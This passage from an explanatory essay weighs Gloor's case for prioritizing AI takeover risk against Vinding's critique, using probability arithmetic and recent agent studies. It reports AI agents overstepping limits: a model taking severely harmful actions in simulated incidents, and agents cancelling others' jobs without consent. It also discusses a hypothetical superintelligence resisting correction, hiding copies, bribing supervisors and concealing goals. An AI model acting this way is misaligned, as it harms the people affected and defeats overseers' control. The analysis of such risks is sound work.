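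Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Even so, it gives Vinding much more support on whether today's models could win than on what goals they have. Models' limited ability also protects us only temporarily, since Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly.

### Is there a first try?

Gloor argues that researchers must get a superintelligence right on the first try, because it would preserve its goals by stopping them from correcting it afterward. Vinding questions what would count as a first try, since a very capable system would come after many slightly weaker ones, and its developers would have learned from those.

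AI development has largely followed Vinding's description. After the security incidents, for example, Anthropic learned from a failure and improved later models. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

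However, its tests before release had not shown how serious the problem was. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their behavior there may be a poor guide to how they would act in the real world.

Gloor's point still holds if "first try" means the first system that could succeed in seizing power. A weaker system has little to gain from a hopeless attempt, so we would expect it to behave well whether or not it would seize power given the chance. Developers can learn a lot from weaker versions about carelessness and a tendency to please graders, which show up early, but much less about a goal that a system has reason to hide. Vinding can answer that no system will ever be able to win, but then his argument no longer rests on the gradual arrival of weaker versions.

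### One system against everyone else

Vinding argues hardest against the claim that a power-seeking AI would prevail. Gloor suggests that a superintelligence could make a fortune on the stock market, sway politicians with faked correspondence and hide copies of itself on computers around the world. Vinding asks why one system should be so much better at this than everyone else. He argues that other people and programs can use the same methods, and that people can build specialized software to stop rogue machines. Even a brilliant system could also be badly informed about threats to its survival, because being clever is not the same as knowing everything.

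The AI would also depend on the civilization it was fighting. Vinding points out that maintaining computers takes countless specialized tools and people spread across the economy. The AI would have to seize all this without ruining it.

Much of the literature on AI catastrophe leaves out this step. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that many described AI in human terms while few considered infrastructure or politics. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the step is impossible. Gloor expects it to become easier as more of the economy runs without people. The AI he describes also wouldn't have to fight everyone at once, since it could stay hidden, bribe its supervisors or offer its services to a government that wanted an advantage over its rivals.

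Vinding expected many specialized programs, but general-purpose models now do much of the work he thought would require separate software. His prediction that no single team would get far ahead of its competitors has held up better, since several companies now offer models of broadly similar ability. An AI that tried to take over would therefore face rivals nearly as capable as itself. However, many of the systems in use are copies of a few models, so a weakness in one copy is likely to exist in the others.

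Copies of an AI can also interfere with each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model had to divide shared resources among themselves to complete eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent received a different number in its instructions, 6.00 when none received a number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Small differences helped the agents avoid all making the same choice. An AI trying to conquer the world with copies of itself would have to solve this problem, as would defenders who all relied on one model.

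Vinding's argument also depends on the many systems on the human side working together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four simulated settings, even though their agents could message one another.

In one setting, researchers had to share a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent. As teams of another model, GPT-5.6-sol, grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. In teams running GPT and Qwen models, agents canceled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

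Agents in these experiments didn't need to want power to leave the group worse off. A world with many AI systems could therefore go badly even if none of them became dominant, and Vinding's doubts about a single dominant system don't rule this out. The experiments also suggest that unity of purpose is an advantage, which gives Gloor's argument a little support, but doing twice as well as a disorganized team is very far from defeating a civilization.

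The teams' problems were often easy to fix. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may have nobody able to give such instructions.

### Software that shares human bias

Software that did exactly what people want would not satisfy Vinding either. He thinks there is a much greater risk that future systems will serve only humans and be indifferent to everyone else, sharing the human bias against other animals, "with catastrophic consequences ensuing." On this view, developers could solve the problem that worries Gloor without reducing most suffering. For example, an obedient AI might make factory farms cheaper and more efficient at its owners' request.

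Unlike a takeover, this danger doesn't require an AI to escape human control or defeat a civilization. People already treat animals this way, and companies already want software that follows their customers' wishes. That makes this danger more likely than a takeover, but not necessarily worse. An AI that had escaped human control could be just as indifferent to animals, and Gloor fears that it would create suffering minds on a far larger scale. To show that the obedient system is the greater danger, Vinding has to compare how much suffering each future would contain as well as how likely each one is.

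## If the aim is to reduce suffering, should AI come first?

At the end of his essay, Vinding estimates how likely Gloor's scenario is. He divides it into eight steps, gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have come true, and multiplies the eight numbers to get the probability of the whole scenario.

| Step | Gloor's credence, as Vinding imagines it | Vinding's own credence |
|---|---|---|
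| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| Product | about 0.77 | about 0.00000004 |

Vinding says he picked the numbers more or less at random, for illustration, though their range shows roughly where he thinks he and Gloor stand. Gloor says only that nobody can rule out a rapid takeoff. None of the eight figures in his column fits a claim that cautious, so they are unfair to him.

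Vinding adds two cases in between. With a probability of 0.5 at every step, the product is about 0.004, and with 0.75 it is about 0.1. A reader who gives every step a 75 percent chance tends to agree with Gloor on each one, but should still give the whole scenario only about a 10 percent chance. Vinding concludes that even this reader has no good reason to let the scenario dominate all others.

### Can eight guesses be multiplied?

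Vinding never lists the eight steps, so readers can't tell which number to change when new evidence arrives. His lowest figure is 0.01. If it stands for rapid self-improvement, a reader impressed by the recent speed-up at Anthropic might raise it to 0.5, which would raise the product to about one in 500,000. If it stands for something else, the same evidence would change the product much less.

Multiplying many guesses also has a known weakness, which is that it can make the final probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk, illustrates this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* with a failed forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done four of them. With two left,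 Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate the probability of a late stage from their present view of the world, without imagining how different the world would be if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can drive the estimated probability of any outcome toward zero. Vinding's calculation with 0.5 at every step makes the same assumption as Silver's forecast but has two more stages.

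Vinding does say that his probabilities are conditional, but his own numbers suggest that it is hard to estimate them that way. Elsewhere in the essay he allows a chance of up to one in a thousand for rapid self-improvement followed by a takeover. His eight figures multiply to about one in 26 million. If the chance of a takeover were one in a thousand, the remaining steps would need a joint probability of about one in 26,000. Those steps include whether a victorious AI would keep its goals and settle space. Someone who had already seen an AI defeat every government on Earth would rate those chances far higher.

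Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional, that he saw no other likely route to revival, and that he had hoped for a result favorable to cryonics. He agreed that it is hard to reason as if one had already seen the early stages succeed. But he thinks that breaking a forecast into steps forces people to think each one through. Businesses routinely use this method to estimate how many people will go from a first contact to a purchase, and he thinks it works much better than guessing the total.

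This is a fair defense of the method, but it helps Vinding less than it helps Kaufman. Kaufman published his steps and revised his model after readers criticized them. A business can also compare its estimate with actual sales.

Vinding's neglect of other routes to astronomical suffering from AI is a bigger problem for his critique. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes disasters that require several conditions at once from those that any one of several conditions would cause. A takeover by a single AI with a fixed goal is the first kind. Astronomical suffering from AI in general is closer to the second, since it might also come from many competing systems or from an obedient system with cruel owners.

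*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that counting routes can also mislead. Suppose there are ten separate routes to a disaster, each with a true chance of 1 percent. A forecaster who guesses 3 percent for each will report a total of 30 percent instead of 10.

### What a low probability leaves open

A small probability does not settle which cause should come first, because the scale of the suffering and the chance of preventing it count too. Roughly:

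expected benefit = probability of the disaster × suffering it would cause × share of that suffering the work would prevent

A hypothetical disaster with a 40 percent chance is a hundred times as likely as an AI takeover at the in-between figure of 0.004. Work on AI would still do more good than work on that disaster if a takeover would cause more than a hundred times as much suffering and both kinds of work were equally effective. A takeover that spread across many solar systems could easily cause a hundred times as much suffering as a disaster confined to Earth.

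Gloor expects critics to call such reasoning Pascalian, meaning that it lets enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability. He answers that superintelligent AI and space settlement are both consistent with the known laws of nature. Vinding replies that a Bugatti in the Stone Age would have been too. Vinding is right that physical possibility is weak evidence of likelihood. But the Pascalian worry applies to a chance of one in 26 million, and hardly to one in ten, since people often insure against risks that likely. Vinding's case against a reader who gives each step a 75 percent chance therefore depends on finding another future with comparable stakes.

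### Settlement by humans

His candidate is human-driven colonization, in which people settle space with advanced tools and stay in charge. Vinding replies that people could cause each of the harms in Gloor's examples, from suffering robot workers to wars between civilizations. He imagines the United States and China carrying their race for growth beyond Earth. He also expects a kind of natural selection among settlers, because those most eager to expand would do most of the expanding.

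Gloor thinks a superintelligence would turn more matter and energy into computation than anyone else could. Vinding sees little reason to think that its spaceships would be much faster than those of a civilization with excellent engineering software. He expects both to find the best methods fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. If the stakes are then about equal, the more likely future deserves more attention, and Vinding thinks human-driven colonization is much more likely.

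The argument about spaceships is good, but the amount of matter that settlers use doesn't determine how much suffering they cause. An AI with an arbitrary goal might fill space with machinery that feels nothing, which Gloor calls the best one could hope for from an AI with badly chosen values. People are more likely to want living beings around them, but also more likely to care when those beings suffer.

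Vinding also gives no probability for human-driven colonization, so he never tests it as severely as he tests Gloor's scenario. It would also require several steps, because people would have to stay in control, settle space on a huge scale, create vast numbers of minds that can suffer, and fail to protect them. At 50 percent each, those four steps have a combined probability of about 6 percent, and splitting them further would lower it again. Human-driven colonization may well be more likely than an AI takeover, but Vinding can't show this by comparing a scenario he splits into eight steps with one he doesn't split at all.

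Vinding weakens one common reason for prioritizing the risk of AI takeover. He suspects that human intuition makes a rogue AI seem worse than it would to someone who cared only about reducing suffering. He adds that many prominent people in AI safety want humanity to survive and stay in control, so their ranking of causes carries less weight for someone with other aims.

### How long would the influence last?

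Gloor argues for prioritizing AI because its effects could be permanent as well as large. He looks for levers that keep working even when nobody can predict events in detail. His examples are the US Constitution, which still matters after more than two centuries, and the League of Nations, whose founders failed to prevent the next war but contributed to the United Nations. He calls AI "the ultimate lever" because a superintelligence would protect its own goals. Gloor kept this argument when he updated his essay eleven months after Vinding's critique.

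Vinding replies that ideas such as Christianity, Islam, liberalism and communism have shaped history as much as technologies have. Ideas and technologies are both hard to influence on a large scale, and changing people's ideas may be the best way to change how they use technology. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that competition would make even an AI's protected values drift.

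The religions are good evidence that influence can last a very long time, but weaker evidence that anyone can steer it, since their founders could hardly have foreseen the Crusades. Gloor's lever would offer more control if it existed, but it requires a system whose goals stay fixed for ages, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that they would.

In a later post on what a future dominated by AI implies, Vinding adds that altruists would need to know in advance which system would gain power. If five systems had equal chances, work that affected only one would lose four-fifths of its expected value. The objection applies to work inside a single company, but much less to a safety method that every developer can use.

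### What each would have altruists do

Vinding supports nearly all of Gloor's proposals, so they disagree less in practice than the two titles suggest. Gloor warns that spreading concern for suffering might achieve nothing if researchers never learn to give an AI the values they intend, and suggests reaching the people likely to control an AI's goals.

These proposals fit Vinding's expectations better than Gloor's. What people care about directly affects the settlement of space if they direct it themselves, but public compassion can affect settlement by a runaway spam filter only if it led someone to build the filter differently.

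Gloor and Vinding also disagree about how much present and future needs compete. Gloor thinks the best way to help the far future is unlikely to be the best way to reduce suffering soon. Vinding agrees that the best project for each goal is probably different, but he expects some projects, such as promoting concern for neglected beings, to do well at both. He further favors work that also helps now because civilization might die out before the far future arrives.

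### The 2019 exchange

In *How much EA analysis of AI safety as a cause area exists?* (2019), published a year after the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how carefully their movement had examined the case for AI safety. He wanted to know whether belief in it had spread because many people had investigated it or because they had copied one another. A reader called beth answered that there was a severe lack of sceptical writing.

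Another reader, antimonyanthony, recommended Vinding's essay as "one of the most thoughtful EA analyses against prioritizing AI safety," although he disagreed with its conclusion and supported the work of Gloor's institute on AI and s-risks. Vinding thanked him and said he supported that work too, but thought altruists devoted far too small a share of their resources to risks that come neither from a sudden takeoff nor from badly written software. He wanted more exploratory research on how s-risks might arise. He blamed the neglect on a habit of imagining that one or a few agents would determine the distant future, which seemed to him much less likely than a future shaped by countless agents competing and cooperating.

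Wei Dai, another participant, doubted this because AI systems might coordinate easily, for example by merging, and advanced AI might greatly increase economies of scale. Vinding answered that agents with a shared goal would still specialize, know different things, and compete to try out different methods. Asked why this mattered for alignment research, he replied that the less the structure of a particular AI determines the future, the less it is worth investing in.

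John Maxwell then said the critique was quite long and asked for a summary, which Anthony wrote. Anthony said the current investment in AI safety made sense only if a catastrophe was reasonably probable, but the dangerous scenarios required several improbable assumptions to all be true. The main assumption was that a computer could acquire the power to achieve goals in the physical world without long trial and error or human cooperation.

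Vinding called the summary "fairly fair" but rejected its first claim. He wrote that whether the investment makes sense depends partly on one's values, and that even a chance of catastrophe above 2 percent would not show that altruists should concentrate on building the right software. In his view, caring about futures that AI controls does not have to mean working mainly on safe software. In an analogy he admitted was imperfect, he said that people who care about futures that humans control don't conclude that they should work mainly on writing safe human genomes.

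The distinction is sound, but the analogy makes software look less important than it is. Nobody designs the genomes of the people who run governments, whereas AI companies already choose how to train their models, and those choices change how the models behave. Vinding's clarification also makes his multiplied probabilities less central to the debate. If a 2 percent chance would not justify putting safe software first, the decision depends on what else the money and effort could achieve.

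### Vinding's later view

In his post on futures dominated by AI, Vinding argues that harmful values could become permanent through slow change as well as through a fast takeoff, and that altruists might be more likely to succeed when they have more time. So he suggests building a movement, saving money for later opportunities, and improving the institutions and public values that will surround AI. He does not claim that these are certainly better than technical work or regulation.

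The same reasoning raises doubts about halting AI development. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall. He does not oppose campaigning for one, but he expects more good from worst-case AI safety, which tries to prevent the worst outcomes even if other safety work fails, and from persuading people to take s-risks seriously.

Vinding objects most to the assumption that human control is good and loss of control is bad. Brian Tomasik, a suffering-focused researcher, sees only a 52 percent probability that human-controlled advanced AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. That is close to even odds, though the estimate doesn't cover how large the difference in suffering would be. If Tomasik is right, keeping humans in charge is a doubtful way to reduce suffering. Other work on AI, such as preventing systems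 from creating minds in agony, would still be valuable.

Vinding now thinks preventing horrific outcomes under AI control is about as morally urgent as preventing them under human control. Although this seems more favorable to AI work than the figure of one chance in 26 million, it doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind about Gloor's scenario, because "AI control" covers far more than a single system with a single goal.

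His more recent writing is less about AI. In his August 2025 post *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding considers the view that nobody has any idea which actions will make the distant future better or worse. If that were true, neither he nor Gloor could rank causes by their long-term effects. Vinding remains sceptical of this view but argues that people who accept it can still devote themselves to reducing suffering as a matter of virtue. His latest book, *Compassionate Purpose* (2026), is a guide to personal development for people who want to reduce extreme suffering.

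### Suffering within AI governance

Leighton and Veldran's *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) brings the two sides closer together. It argues that discussions of AI safety should pay much more attention to suffering, and warns that aligning powerful AI with present values could preserve and amplify society's moral failings, and perhaps make them permanent. This danger is close to the one Vinding saw in software that shares human bias against animals. But the worry about permanence resembles Gloor's, and it gives people who share Vinding's concern a reason to work on AI itself.

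*Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, from Vinding's former organization, the Center for Reducing Suffering, recommends giving AI serious attention without letting it crowd out everything else. It notes that AI as a whole already attracts much effort, which lowers the value of adding more, but that some parts of the field remain highly neglected, including artificial suffering and worst-case safety. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes comparing such areas by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable the problem is and how little attention it gets.

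According to its *Update and fundraising call* (2026), the Center for Reducing Suffering has about three full-time staff and hopes to raise $100,000 by March 2027. It would use the money to hire one or two researchers in AI governance or space governance, so this small budget could go toward either the future that worries Gloor or the one that worries Vinding.
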